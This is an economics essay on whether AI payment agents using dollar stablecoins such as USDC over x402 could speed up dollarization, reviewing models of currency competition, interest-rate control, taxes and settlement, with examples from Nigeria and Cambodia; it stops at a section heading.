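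Users have a strong reason to hold dollar stablecoins when local inflation is high. Suppose prices rise 40 percent in a year and the exchange rate moves with them. A family that keeps its savings in local cash loses 29 percent of their value. If it instead buys stablecoins at a 4.5 percent premium and dollar inflation is 3 percent, it loses about 7 percent, plus the cost of changing back. Part of the seigniorage that the state counts as lost is a tax this family no longer pays. At 10 percent inflation, however, cash loses 9 percent and stablecoins still lose 7, so the protection is worth little, and a bank deposit that pays reasonable interest would be better.

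The family benefits from buying stablecoins, but its purchase slightly weakens the local currency for neighbors who are paid in it and have no savings to move. Whether that justifies stopping the family depends on what the government does next. Despite its warnings, the BIS concedes that competition from tokens could push governments toward stable prices, sounder budgets and better domestic payment systems. Restrictions that protect a well-run currency during a panic are easier to defend than those that keep people in a currency whose value their government is eroding through inflation.

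### Whether payment agents will speed up dollarization

Agarwala predicts that tokens for machine payments will eventually cause widespread dollarization in emerging economies. Agents need money that software can handle, the new payment protocols mostly use dollar tokens, and companies in Lagos or Jakarta already pay for cloud computing and AI models in dollars. Agarwala calls the resulting system the "compute-dollar", by analogy with the oil trade that helped sustain demand for dollars after 1971.

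Measurements support the first part of this argument. Agents that use x402 pay almost entirely in USDC, and households in unstable economies buy dollar tokens. But the paper gives no evidence that the first trend causes the second. Its own examples suggest a reason for doubt, since a Lagos startup that already pays an American cloud company in dollars doesn't replace any naira payments by switching to USDC.

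Known x402 payments over sixteen months came to about 0.02 percent of the current stock of stablecoins. The number of those payments grew in 2026 while the stock shrank. These totals do not yet support the prediction, but they do not refute it either, since crypto trading could easily hide a small effect.

Even if agents made a very large volume of payments, they might need few tokens. If agents paid $1 trillion a year and held each token for one day before spending it, they would need an average balance of $2.7 billion, or about $83 billion if they held each token for a month. Bank funding and demand for Treasury bills depend on this balance, just as seigniorage does. Agents would have a much greater effect if they persuaded firms to leave working capital in tokens, or if households let them move savings out of the local currency whenever inflation rose.

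Industry forecasts cited by the BIS put the stablecoin market at $2 trillion to $4 trillion by 2030. To reach even $2 trillion by the end of 2030, the market would have to grow about 63 percent a year from its November 2026 level. Agents might contribute to such growth, but a forecast of total supply cannot show how much of it would replace naira or lira. To find out, researchers would need to follow firms before and after they adopt payment agents and record which currencies they held, which they paid with and which their suppliers asked for.

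## Economic models of competing currencies

Nearly all tokens in use are issued by private companies but denominated in dollars, so market data provide little evidence of how private units would compete with state money or with each other. Economists have mostly studied that question in theory. The models below treat the users of money as people, so the conclusions about payment agents are inferred from the models' assumptions.

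### Hayek's proposal and its critics

In *Denationalisation of Money* (1976), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek proposed ending the state's monopoly on issuing money. Any bank could issue a currency in its own unit, with a floating exchange rate against the others. The issuer would announce a basket of commodities and adjust the currency's supply so that it kept buying the same basket. If the bank issued too much, newspapers would report the fall in value and customers would switch to a steadier currency, so good money would drive out bad, as in Thiers' law.

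White (2015) notes that Hayek could only imagine a market in competing private currencies, whereas cryptocurrencies now provide one to study. They test his idea only in part, because Bitcoin's supply follows a fixed schedule and nobody adjusts it to keep the price stable, as Hayek expected private issuers to do.

In 1960, the American economist Milton Friedman objected to private money that its issuer need not redeem. He argued that as long as a note buys more than it costs to print, its issuer gains by printing another, so competition would lead to unlimited inflation. He later doubted that people would switch from a familiar currency to a private one unless inflation was severe.

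In 1974 the economist Benjamin Klein argued that reputation could restrain issuers. Suppose an issuer has $1 billion in circulation and earns 4 percent a year on it. If it values that continuing income at ten times the yearly amount, its reputation is worth $400 million. It would gain by cheating if it could issue another $1 billion before anyone reacted. If customers noticed after $100 million, it would lose more than it gained.

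Payment agents could check a currency's supply and price before every payment, so an issuer could add less to the supply unnoticed. But they could also move money to whichever issuer pays holders most. If that competition cut the issuer's margin from 4 percent to 0.5 percent, its reputation would be worth only $50 million, and it would gain by issuing an extra $100 million even if doing so destroyed that reputation. The restraint Klein describes works only if issuers keep some of the profit that competition tends to remove.

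### Why the exchange rate between two monies can be arbitrary

Hayek expected customers to judge each currency by its value. Kareken and Wallace (1981), in *On the Indeterminacy of Equilibrium Exchange Rates*, show that this value may be indeterminate if people want money only for trade and do not care which currency they hold.

Suppose 1,000 crowns and 500 ducats circulate, both supplies are fixed, and every seller accepts either currency. Neither issuer redeems its money. People want to hold money worth 100 baskets of goods in total. Let e be the price of a ducat in crowns and P the price of a basket in crowns. The value of all the money must equal the amount people want to hold:

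M1 + e·M2 = P·L

Here M1 is the number of crowns, M2 the number of ducats and L the 100 baskets, so 1,000 + 500e = 100P. This single equation has two unknowns, e and P, and each row of the table satisfies it.

| Crowns per ducat (e) | Price of a basket in crowns (P) | Value of all crowns | Value of all ducats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 baskets | Nothing |
| 1 | 15 | 66.7 baskets | 33.3 baskets |
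| 2 | 20 | 50 baskets | 50 baskets |

Any of these rates can last if people expect it to. People could not expect the ducat to gain 5 percent over the next year, because then nobody would hold crowns. But a sudden change of belief could move the rate from 1 to 2. Crown holders would then lose a quarter of their purchasing power to ducat holders, even though the supply of neither currency had changed.

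The exchange rate between competing currencies does not have to be constant when the future is uncertain. Schilling and Uhlig model competition between bitcoin and a dollar whose value a central bank controls. In the simplest version, the bitcoin price is a martingale, so the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's.

In *Bitcoin 1, Bitcoin 2*, Garratt and Wallace (2016) argue that bitcoin meets the conditions for indeterminacy better than state currencies do. It pays no income, and people accept it only because they expect others to accept it later. In their model, people cannot know in advance when bitcoin will become worthless, because nobody would accept it just before then. But they may reasonably hold it despite a 1 percent chance of collapse in each period, which makes the chance of a collapse within 68 periods almost one half.

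A Cato Institute commentary warns that "Bitcoin" in such models is a theoretical object that may not correspond to the actual currency. This matters most for the assumption that bitcoin and dollars are perfect substitutes, since few shops treat them as interchangeable.

### What makes the exchange rate definite

The exchange rate is definite only if people have some reason to hold one money in particular. Suppose people want to hold 100 baskets' worth of money and need 60 baskets' worth of it for goods sold only for crowns. All crowns together must then be worth at least 60 baskets, so P is at most 16.67 and e is at most 1.33. If people need the other 40 baskets' worth for goods sold only for ducats, e must be exactly 1.33.

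Garratt and Wallace name two features of state currencies that can create separate demand for each one: people must pay taxes in the state's money, and prices in that money are slow to change. Capital controls, which restrict the movement of money across borders, can also make the exchange rate determinate. In *Samuelson's Consumption-Loan Model With Country-Specific Fiat Monies* (Wallace and Kareken, 1978), the floating rate is indeterminate only when there are no such controls.

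Storage costs also affect which currencies people hold. Garratt and Wallace consider a state currency that is costly to store because it is physical. If bitcoin's price were certain to stay constant, people would no longer hold the state currency alongside it, but both can circulate if bitcoin might collapse. For someone indifferent to risk, a 1 percent chance of collapse offsets a 1 percent storage cost.

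Redemption keeps the exchange rate e between dollar tokens and dollars close to 1 as long as people trust the issuer. The exchange rate may therefore be indeterminate between dollars and bitcoin, or between dollars and a new unit of computing, but not between a dollar deposit and a sound dollar token.

Payment agents would make near-perfect substitution more realistic by comparing currencies instantly and converting between them cheaply. Their principals would still need state money but could hold it for less time. Suppose agents bought crowns only immediately before a payment, reducing the separate demand for crowns from 60 baskets to 6. If total demand for money stayed at 100, the highest possible value of e would rise from 1.33 to about 31. A requirement to pay in crowns would still support their value, but beliefs could move the exchange rate over a much wider range.

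### Why private issuers create too much money

*Can Currency Competition Work?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches, 2017) examines Friedman's objection in a formal model. Buyers need money because sellers do not know them and will not give them credit. Buyers can pay with several equally useful brands of token. Anyone can check that a token is genuine and see how many of each brand exist. Many issuers produce each brand, much as miners produce bitcoin, and nobody promises to redeem the tokens.

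Let φ be the amount of goods that a token buys and c(Δ) the cost of making Δ new tokens. Each issuer chooses Δ to maximize its profit, φΔ − c(Δ). It therefore mints until the cost of making one more token equals φ.

Suppose that minting Δ tokens in a period costs the issuers of one brand a combined 0.005Δ² baskets, so that the next token costs 0.01Δ. If a token buys one basket, they mint 100 tokens in every period, and after 50 periods there are 5,000. If people want to hold only 5,000 baskets' worth of this brand, further minting must lower its value. Issuers mint fewer tokens as the value falls, but they stop only when a token buys nothing. The price therefore cannot be stable when each additional token costs more than the last.

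Competing private currencies can hold a stable value, as Hayek envisioned, if each token costs the same amount to make, up to a sufficiently large number. The token's value can then settle at that cost, where minting another earns no profit. But under the same assumptions, people who expect the token to lose value will hold less of it, which lowers its value. This self-fulfilling inflation can continue until the token is almost worthless, and the model gives no reason to expect the stable outcome instead. Everyone in the model can also settle on a single brand of token, but the model doesn't determine which one.

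Even stable private money is not ideal in this model. Holding it earns nothing, so people hold too little and miss some worthwhile trades. To prevent this, money would have to gain value fast enough to compensate people for waiting to spend it. That would normally require its supply to shrink, but private issuers do not buy back their tokens when they can profit by minting more.

These results do not refute Klein, because no issuer in the model owns a brand. Each is too small to affect the token's price, so none has a reputation to protect. Circle, by contrast, has the sole right to issue USDC and must redeem it. Unwanted USDC returns to Circle, so Circle is tempted mainly to hold risky assets as backing rather than to mint tokens without limit. The model therefore applies better to a mined currency than to the tokens agents mostly use now.

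Payment agents make some of the model's assumptions more realistic. Software can easily verify a token's supply on a public ledger, and it has no habitual loyalty to one brand. But the model also assumes that users foresee every currency's value in every future period, and an agent cannot know how many tokens an issuer will create next year.

### What a fixed issuance program can achieve

Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches find that a limit on new tokens can make prices stable even when the cost of minting rises. In their example, a program allows a set number of new tokens in each period until some date, after which the supply stops growing and the token's value can settle. Bitcoin has a similar limit, set at 21 million coins.

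Users must trust that the program's limit on the currency's supply will hold. Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches call this limit a "quasi-commitment" because enough participants in the network can agree to change the code. They also assume a fixed number of currencies, whereas in practice anyone can start another with its own limit.

A fixed supply also cannot respond to changes in demand. If all 21 million bitcoins exist and people want to hold bitcoin worth 21 million baskets of goods, each coin buys one basket. If they later want to hold twice as much, each coin buys two, and anyone who owes coins has to give up twice as many goods to repay them. Hayek's issuer would keep the money's value stable by creating more of it when demand rose. A program that fixes the supply prevents over-issue, but it also prevents this adjustment.

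### How a state money can compete

A state that issues its own money beside private tokens can do better than private issuers alone, but not just by controlling how fast its money supply grows. If the state shrinks its supply every year so that its money gains value, private tokens must gain value at the same rate or nobody will hold them. Their rising value encourages issuers to mint more, which cancels the state's reduction, so money cannot keep gaining value while people still hold private tokens.

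The outcome changes if the state instead commits to the total value of its money. Suppose people want to hold money worth 900 baskets of goods when it earns nothing and 1,000 baskets when it gains 2 percent a year. The state promises to keep the total at 1,000 baskets. People will hold that much only if the money gains at least 2 percent a year, so each year the state must buy back 20 baskets' worth, which it pays for with taxes.

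Private tokens would also have to gain 2 percent a year. Their issuers would respond by minting more until the tokens were worth more than all the money people wanted to hold. People in the model foresee this, so the tokens have no value from the start. The same is true if a fixed program limits the supply, because coins gaining 2 percent a year would be worth seven times as much after a century and would eventually exceed any fixed demand for money.

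In this model, the state drives out private money by offering a better return, without banning it. To do so, it needs the power to tax and a credible promise. Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches also find a private alternative, in which automatic issuers own productive assets and use the income to buy back tokens. A stablecoin would offer a similar benefit if its issuer could pass the interest earned on its reserves to holders.

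Governments often respond to currency competition in less than ideal ways. Gruben and McLeod show that closer competition can lower or raise inflation, depending on why a government creates money. To illustrate their reasoning with an invented formula and numbers, suppose yearly seigniorage is π × 100 × exp(−aπ), where π is the inflation rate and a measures how readily people leave the currency as inflation rises.

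If a is 2, seigniorage is highest at 50 percent inflation. If a better substitute raises a to 4, that rate falls to 25 percent. But a government that needs exactly 8 units of seigniorage must raise inflation from about 10 percent to 14 percent, because people now hold less of its money. If it needs 10 units, no steady inflation rate will raise enough, and trying to do so can lead to hyperinflation.

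Latin America's experience mostly fits the favorable case. Gruben and McLeod report that average inflation in developing countries fell from 380 percent in 1990 to about 6 percent in 2003. During the 1990s, the average dollar share of deposits in twelve Latin American countries rose from about 30 to 50 percent. Gruben and McLeod's statistical tests suggest that dollar competition helped reduce inflation. But people's dollar holdings are hard to measure, and governments were also opening their economies and improving their budgets, which may have lowered inflation too.

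### A global currency beside two national currencies

A money that circulates in several countries can also link their interest rates. *Cryptocurrencies, currency competition, and the impossible trinity* (Benigno, Schilling and Uhlig, 2022) studies two national currencies and one global currency used in both countries. If a global coin costs 1,500 naira in Nigeria and 5 reais in Brazil, one real is worth 300 naira.

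1. Nigerians will hold both naira and coins for payments only if they expect neither to gain on the other. The coin must therefore stay at 1,500 naira.
2. Brazilians face the same choice, so the coin must stay at 5 reais.
3. The exchange rate must then stay at 300 naira per real, even if no Nigerian shop accepts reais and no Brazilian shop accepts naira.
4. If naira bonds paid 15 percent and bonds in reais paid 10 percent, investors would buy only naira bonds, because they would expect no loss on the exchange rate. The two interest rates must therefore be equal.

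Let S be the price of a real in naira, and let i and i* be the interest rates in Nigeria and Brazil. Free trade in bonds requires (1 + i)/(1 + i*) = S next year/S this year. If S is constant, both sides equal 1, so i = i*. Under uncertainty, the exchange rate can move, but investors expect no change on average after adjusting for risk, and the interest rates are still equal.

This adds to the "impossible trinity", the principle that a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest rate policy all at once. A country normally keeps control of its interest rate by letting its currency float. In this model, the country loses that control even though its currency floats. The result depends on these assumptions:

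- People in both countries can trade bonds and insure against every risk without cost or restriction.
- The global currency has a positive value, and people in both countries use it beside their own money.
- It is exactly as useful for payments as the national currency, and money provides that benefit as soon as someone acquires it.
- National money pays no interest, and people cannot use bonds to make payments.

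### What happens to a country that sets a different rate

If Nigeria sets its interest rate at 15 percent while Brazil keeps its rate at 10 percent, investors must expect the naira to fall by enough to offset the difference in interest. One real should rise from 300 to about 314 naira. If the coin stays at 5 reais, its price rises from 1,500 to about 1,568 naira. Nigerians then prefer to hold coins for payments and abandon the naira as a medium of exchange.

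Nigeria can keep the coin out by setting a lower interest rate than Brazil. At 8 percent, investors expect the price of a real to fall to about 295 naira and the price of a coin to about 1,473. Nigerians would lose by holding coins, so they use only naira. But Brazil may respond by cutting its own rate, and in the model neither country can go below zero. A central bank that needs high rates to control inflation also cannot use this strategy.

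Paying interest on money would give central banks more freedom to set interest rates. If naira deposits paid about 4.5 percent and deposits in reais paid nothing, the naira deposits would match the coin's return even as the naira fell. Nigeria could then keep bond rates near 15 percent while Brazil's stayed at 10 percent. The basic model does not include interest on money, but this result follows from the same comparison of returns.

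Benigno and colleagues also consider a global currency that an issuer backs with government bonds. If the bonds pay 4 percent and the issuer keeps 1 percent as a fee, the global currency gains 3 percent a year and drives out national money that pays nothing. The central bank must cut its rate to 1 percent to keep its own money in use. If the issuer keeps all 4 percent, the global currency's price is constant and both currencies can circulate. In the United States, dollar stablecoins resemble this arrangement because their issuers generally keep the interest.

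A worldwide dollar token would affect countries unequally. Benigno and colleagues note that dollars circulate abroad but foreign currencies do not circulate in the United States. A country whose residents pay in both dollars and local currency therefore could not set its interest rate above the American rate, while the Federal Reserve would remain free to set its own. Local currencies survived past dollarizations, which suggests that dollars were not perfect substitutes for them.

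### How close the substitutes must be

Benigno and colleagues therefore also allow each money to be more useful for some purchases. In one version, a number ψ measures how much people gain from holding a mixture of the two monies. Perfect substitutes have ψ = 0. When people use all the currencies, Nigeria's interest rate must satisfy:

i/(1 + i) = α × i*/(1 + i*)

Here α lies between 1/(1 + ψ)² and (1 + ψ)². If Brazil's rate is 10 percent and ψ is 0.5, the widest possible range for Nigeria's rate is about 4.2 to 25.7 percent. If ψ falls to 0.05, the range shrinks to between 9.0 and 11.1 percent.

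Payment agents could reduce ψ by making it easy to pay any seller in any currency, but they cannot make the other assumptions true. The Lagos trader's agent may be able to buy USDC in seconds but still have no legal way to move a large sum out of the country or buy Brazilian bonds. It also cannot insure the trader against every possible change in income.

Fast agents could weaken the pressure on interest rates. The model depends on people giving up bond interest while they hold money. At 15 percent a year, someone who holds $1,000 worth of naira for a month gives up about $12.50 in interest. An agent that sells a bond an hour before it pays gives up less than two cents. It has little reason to abandon the naira to save so little, so Nigeria could keep a higher rate than the model allows. This requires a bond market that the agent can use quickly and cheaply, which many countries lack.

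In another version, people always need some home money, however high its interest rate, so they never abandon it completely and the central bank keeps more control. Benigno and colleagues warn central banks not to rely on this, because payment systems change and too much use of independent monetary policy could encourage people to find ways to do without home money.

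## What keeps state money in use: taxes, prices and final settlement

Benigno and colleagues warn that people might learn to do without their home currency. Two economists made a similar argument in 1999, that computers could make central bank money unnecessary, and others replied the following year. They debated what keeps state money in use besides convenience: taxes, its role as the unit for wages and debts, and final settlement, the transfer that ends a debt for good.

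### The argument that computers could replace central bank money

The more radical case came from Mervyn King, then deputy governor of the Bank of England. King (1999), in *Challenges for Monetary Policy*, described how a purchase might one day take place without any money:

1. The two parties' computers instantly verify that the buyer can pay.
2. A program that the buyer set up in advance chooses which assets to sell. For a $1,000 purchase, it might choose 20 shares in a bond fund at $50 each.
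3. The value moves directly from the buyer's electronic account to the seller's.
4. The seller's own program puts the proceeds into whatever assets the seller prefers, such as gold.

Neither party holds money before or after the sale. They still need a unit for prices, but King thought governments could define one much as they define weights and measures, perhaps by reference to commodities. Banks would not need reserves, so the monopoly on creating them would be worthless and the central bank could no longer control interest rates.

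King saw only a practical obstacle, a lack of computing power. Payment agents can already do much of what he described, but the tokens they use keep their value because holders can redeem them for bank money, which would not be possible in King's system.

Benjamin Friedman's *The Future of Monetary Policy* (1999) made a less drastic argument. American banks held under $50 billion of reserves, while the country's debt securities were worth $13.6 trillion. Yet the Federal Reserve could move interest rates across that market by buying $1 billion or $5 billion of securities in a year, because banks needed reserves and could get them only from the Federal Reserve.

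Friedman thought this need might fade within 25 years. Banks were losing business to lenders that hold no reserves, and the banks' share of the assets of American financial firms had fallen from 51 percent in 1950 to 24 percent. Banks could also cancel their debts to each other in private clearing systems. Shops might accept prepaid subway cards and pay each other with the balances, without redeeming them for dollars. The central bank would then be "an army with only a signal corps", able to announce an interest rate but not to enforce it.

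USDC resembles those subway-card balances because a seller can accept it and spend it again without using a bank. Friedman imagined that card issuers would not need to hold a dollar in the bank for every dollar on the cards. The GENIUS Act requires full backing for stablecoins but lets issuers hold much of that backing in government debt, so a larger supply of tokens need not increase banks' demand for reserves.

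### How a central bank can set interest rates with very few reserves

Woodford (2000), in *Monetary Policy in a World Without Money*, replied that a central bank can set the interest rate it pays on reserves instead of making them scarce. New Zealand already did this with an interest-rate corridor. Its central bank lent to banks overnight at 0.25 percentage points above its target rate and paid 0.25 points below the target on reserves they left with it.

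Suppose a central bank's target for the overnight interest rate is 5 percent, and it lends to banks at 5.25 percent and pays 4.75 percent on their deposits. No bank will then pay another more than 5.25 percent for an overnight loan, or lend to another for less than 4.75 percent.

Within the corridor, the rate depends on the chance that a bank will end the day short of reserves. A bank that lends at 5 percent gains 0.25 points if it turns out to have reserves to spare, and loses 0.25 points if it has to borrow them back from the central bank. If p is the chance of ending the day short, the two balance when:

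Overnight rate = deposit rate + p × (lending rate − deposit rate)

| Target | Deposit rate | Lending rate | Overnight rate if p = 50% | Overnight rate if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 5.25% | 5.00% | 4.85% |
| 6% | 5.75% | 6.25% | 6.00% | 5.85% |

To raise market rates by one point, the central bank raises both of its own rates by one point and does not have to remove any reserves. New Zealand's banks together usually held only about NZ$20 million in reserves. From March 1999 to the middle of 2000, the overnight rate equaled the target on all but 11 days, even though the target rose five times. Twice, large government payments left banks short of reserves, and the rate briefly rose above the target.

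Woodford then considered King's case, in which banks settle everything privately and have no special use for reserves. The central bank leaves a small amount of reserves outstanding and pays, say, 6 percent on them. No bank will lend elsewhere for less than 6 percent. If other equally safe loans paid more, no bank would want to hold the reserves, but somebody has to hold them. The market rate must therefore be 6 percent.

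A private company can choose how much to borrow or what interest to offer, but the market decides the other. The Federal Reserve can choose both the quantity of its balances and the interest they pay, because a dollar in a Fed account is what every other dollar contract promises to deliver. Woodford acknowledged that this power matters only to the extent that people still make contracts in the currency.

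Rogers (2011), in *The Failure of Woodford's Model of the Channel System*, objects that a corridor collapses unless banks make their final settlements at the central bank. This is a fair criticism of the corridor, since banks that settled elsewhere would have no reason to borrow reserves. It is a weaker objection to Woodford's last case, which needs only the deposit rate and a unit defined by the central bank's liabilities. The United States paid no interest on reserves when Woodford wrote, but it has paid interest on them since 2008.

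### The state's power behind the central bank

In *Can Central Banking Survive the IT Revolution?*, Goodhart (2000) attributes the central bank's control to the government behind it. A central bank can offer better terms than any commercial lender or borrower because it does not have to make a profit. If it pays 6 percent on $100 billion of liabilities while its assets earn 4 percent, it loses $2 billion a year. A private bank could not sustain such losses, but a treasury can cover them for the central bank.

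The economist Kevin Dowd doubted that governments would accept such losses. Goodhart replied that governments could instead change the law to make banks use the central bank. He also expected cash to survive, because criminals and tax evaders worry that electronic payments could leave a record.

In *Decoupling at the Margin*, Friedman (2000) used the name "one drug dealer" argument for the point that some people may always want cash. He replied that their demand need not rise and fall with the rest of the economy. He accepted that a central bank can always set an interest rate on its own liabilities, but asked whether that rate would still affect anyone's decisions. If only $100,000 of long-term Treasury bonds remained, the Federal Reserve could easily push their yield to zero, but households and firms would go on borrowing at other rates.

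Friedman also suspected that New Zealand's central bank could manage with tiny transactions only because banks knew it could make enormous ones. If they stopped believing this, its announcements would lose their effect.

A later model gives some support to the concern about decoupling. In Piazzesi and Schneider's *Monetary Policy with a Layered Payment System*, the central bank influences the interest rates that guide households and firms only indirectly, by changing how much deposit money banks want to create. If payment agents replaced deposits with fully backed tokens, that influence would probably weaken, though the central bank would still control the rate on reserves.

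### Taxes and last-minute conversion

In *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level*, Cochrane (2021) argues that taxes can give state money value even if nobody uses it for anything else. Adam Smith suggested in the eighteenth century that a prince could give paper money value by requiring people to pay part of their taxes in it.

Suppose a government prints 1,200 crowns in the morning to repay its bonds. By evening it collects taxes worth 100 baskets of goods, and nobody wants to keep crowns overnight. People with more crowns than they owe in taxes try to spend the excess, while people with too few sell goods to get more. The price settles at 12 crowns a basket, because at that price taxes absorb all 1,200 crowns. If the taxes were worth only 80 baskets, the price would be 15 crowns. When the example is extended beyond one day, the value of the money depends on how much people expect future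 taxes to exceed government spending.

The Lagos trader could therefore keep only dollar tokens and have its agent buy naira an hour before a tax payment is due. It would hold almost no naira, but would still have to give up dollar tokens to get them. Cochrane's *Money as Stock* shows that the price level can be determinate even when people hold no money overnight. Last-minute conversion thus removes most of the demand to hold naira without making naira worthless.

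This is a theory about the value of money, and it is difficult to test. Cochrane says it fits the data exactly as well as standard models can, so evidence for it has to come from how governments behave. The theory also gives little reason to think a currency will hold its value if people expect its government to run deficits indefinitely.

In 1999 Friedman thought requiring people to pay taxes in bank money would not be enough to preserve monetary policy, because central banks mainly need to influence private spending. But a year later he saw promise in a similar proposal from Jerry Jordan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, to make people pay all taxes in central bank money. Friedman preferred payment in ordinary bank deposits subject to reserve requirements. Most firms and individuals pay taxes, often in large amounts, so demand for this money would grow and shrink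 with the economy.

That link holds even if the trader's agent buys naira just before paying the tax. If the trader's taxable profit doubles, the agent has to buy about twice as many naira. But the tax does not determine which money the trader borrows, saves or uses to pay suppliers.

### Cambodia, where people pay taxes in riel and save in dollars

Cambodia has long collected taxes in riel, a currency its people use for only part of their economic lives. The Khmer Rouge abolished money and blew up the central bank in the 1970s. When a new government brought back the riel in 1980, people preferred gold and even rice.

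People in Cambodia later paid taxes and utility bills in riel, and the government paid salaries in it, but most shops, hotels and restaurants in the capital quoted prices in dollars (Finance Magnates, *Pol Pot Legacy Leaves Cambodian Riel Battling Dollar's Supremacy*). The government never officially adopted the dollar, according to the National Bank of Cambodia's *Dollarization in Cambodia* (2016). Yet AMRO (2026), a regional economic monitor, reports that dollars made up 83.4 percent of broad money (mostly cash and bank deposits) at the end of 2025.

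*Dollarization in Cambodia* (Duma, 2011) finds that dollar use kept growing in the 2000s while the economy and politics became more stable, and that the supply of riel grew too. Flight from a failing currency therefore does not explain the growth. Dollars came in through garment exports, tourism, foreign investment and aid. They circulated mainly in the cities, while people in the countryside used riel.

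Taxes may have helped the riel survive, but they did not make it the country's main money. This is only one case, and nobody knows how much smaller the riel's share would be if the government had accepted taxes in dollars. The way dollars arrived also matters for payment agents. If foreign customers' agents pay a city's firms in dollar tokens, those firms can build up dollar balances and pay each other from them, even if the local currency is sound and the tax office accepts only that currency.

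### Wages, debts and the unit of account

People keep using a unit of account partly because each person's income and expenses are tied to other people's. Suppose the Lagos trader pays an employee $200 a month instead of 300,000 naira, the same amount at 1,500 naira to the dollar. The employee's rent is 150,000 naira. If the naira strengthens to 1,350, her salary is worth 270,000 naira, and she has 120,000 left after rent instead of 150,000, a fifth less.

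She could avoid this risk if her landlord also charged in dollars. But he may have a naira mortgage, and his bank owes its depositors naira. Each has a reason to wait for the others to switch. A payment agent can convert her salary in seconds, but fast conversion does not remove the risk of earning in one currency and owing in another. The agent could buy protection against exchange-rate changes, but that costs money.

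This inertia favors whichever unit people already use, so in Cambodia it favors the dollar. Some people there still judge prices in dollars when they pay in riel, according to CamTech's *Dollarization in Cambodia* (2025). A government might try to change this habit through wages, for example. In March 2026, Cambodia's central bank and the United Nations Development Programme launched a policy brief on dollarization and wages in garment, footwear and bag factories (UNDP, 2026).

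A government can also require people to use its unit of account. King (2001), in *Monetary Policy in the Information Economy*, thought a single official unit was more likely than competition between, say, a Microsoft dollar and a Wal-Mart dollar. He cited the rule that British shops could no longer sell goods in imperial measures alone. A similar rule for currency is easier to enforce on a shop in Lagos than on two programs in different countries that agree on a price for rainfall data.

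Agents also buy many things that have never had a naira price. A new online data service can quote dollars from the first day because it has no old contracts to renegotiate. Existing wages, rents and loans would thus keep much of the present economy in naira, while new kinds of trade would be priced in another unit of account.

### Final settlement and lending in a crisis

*Legal and Policy Aspects of the Central Bank's Role* (Johnson and Steigerwald, 2007) describes how banks settle with each other through layers of accounts, with the central bank at the top. Even private clearing systems often make their final settlement through the central bank. In 1999 the American system CHIPS offset banks' debts to each other during the day, then settled what remained through the Federal Reserve.

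A central bank that controls settlement can strongly influence interest rates. In January 1993, before it adopted the corridor, New Zealand's central bank cut its target for reserves from NZ$20 million to zero, and the overnight rate immediately rose five percentage points. Banks reacted so strongly to such a small cut because they had to settle in reserves.

Token payments reduce this dependence. If agents make $1 million of USDC payments in a day and holders redeem $20,000 of tokens, only the $20,000 has to pass through the banks. Woodford still saw reasons for banks to settle at the central bank, which cannot run out of its own money and handles the government's payments. The government can also require banks to settle there. Goodhart cites an IMF study that reached a conclusion similar to his own, based on a law that forces banks that end the day in debt to borrow from the central bank.

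Private settlement is most vulnerable in a crisis. King's system works only while every asset has a reliable market price. If the bond fund's shares fall from $50 to $40, someone paying $1,000 must sell 25 shares instead of 20. If everyone does this at once, the price falls further. A central bank can stop the fall by lending against the shares or buying them with new money. Better computers can speed up the sales, but they cannot provide a buyer with unlimited funds.

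This protection helps a currency only if people have debts in it. AMRO finds that Cambodia's central bank is less able than most to rescue banks, because so much of the country's money is in dollars. Cambodians have kept using dollars anyway, so the prospect of emergency loans in riel has evidently not been enough to bring their savings back into riel.

### If only conversions touched state money

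Suppose payment agents made most of the world's transactions in dollar tokens, and people needed bank money only when they converted tokens to pay wages, rent or taxes. Settlement would be the first of the three supports to weaken, since few payments would pass through the central bank unless the law required it. Taxes would still create demand for each state's money, but wages and debts would do more to keep the state's unit in use, as long as people still fixed them in it.

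The Federal Reserve would keep much of its influence in this case because American wages and debts, like the tokens, would still be in dollars. If it raised its rate from 4 to 5 percent, the return on new Treasury bills would rise, and dollar borrowers would soon pay more. Woodford's argument works well here because the tokens are claims on the same dollar that the Federal Reserve defines.

Nigeria's central bank could set the rate on naira just as precisely, but the rate would affect less of the economy. Suppose the Lagos trader needs to borrow the equivalent of 10 million naira for a year. If it borrows entirely in naira, a rise of two percentage points costs it 200,000 naira. If its agents buy data and computing on dollar credit and it borrows only 1 million naira for wages, the same rise costs it 20,000 naira. The higher rate might also strengthen the naira, making the dollar debt cheaper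 to repay. That would give the trader a reason to spend more when the central bank wanted it to spend less.

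## Which money AI agents choose

If software made most payments, the money in use would depend on who or what chooses it. When the Lagos trader's agent buys rainfall records, the AI model could choose the currency, but several people and settings can also fix it, most of them before the model decides anything.

| Who or what decides | How it can fix the currency | In the Lagos purchase |
|---|---|---|
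| Principal | Funds the wallet | The trader bought USDC |
| Mandate | Lists the permitted monies | It permits only USDC |
| Wallet developer | Chooses which monies the wallet can hold and convert | The wallet supports dollar tokens but not naira |
| Seller | Names the money it accepts | It asks for USDC |
| Protocol | Offers ready-made settlement for some monies | x402 works most easily with blockchain tokens |
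| Model | Picks from whatever is left | It has nothing left to pick |

### Why x402 payments are almost all in USDC

Sellers' terms are the most direct explanation for USDC's near-total share of x402 payments. On x402, the seller's server specifies the token before the agent signs anything. Even an agent running on a model strongly biased toward bitcoin, with a looser mandate, would have to pay in USDC or go without the records. If the seller asked for bitcoin instead, any agent buying the records would have to obtain some, whichever model it ran on.

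The protocol's defaults probably explain the sellers' terms. A seller who follows the specification's example asks for USDC. To ask for something else, a seller needs a facilitator that can handle it and customers who hold it. This is an inference, because payment records show the sellers' terms but not their reasons.

Spending mandates tend to reinforce the dollar. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends stating an agent's spending limits in stablecoin terms and listing the stablecoins it may use, since a normally acceptable token may be too risky once its price falls below a dollar. A trader who limits an agent to $500 a week already uses the dollar as the unit of account for that budget, whatever the agent pays with.

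The seller and the mandate may leave no choice at the moment of payment, but a model's own preference can still matter earlier, when a shop owner asks an AI assistant to set up a payment page or the trader asks one where to keep its cash for a year. Investors already rely on such advice. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) cites research showing that share trading drops while ChatGPT is out of service.

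### The Bitcoin Policy Institute study

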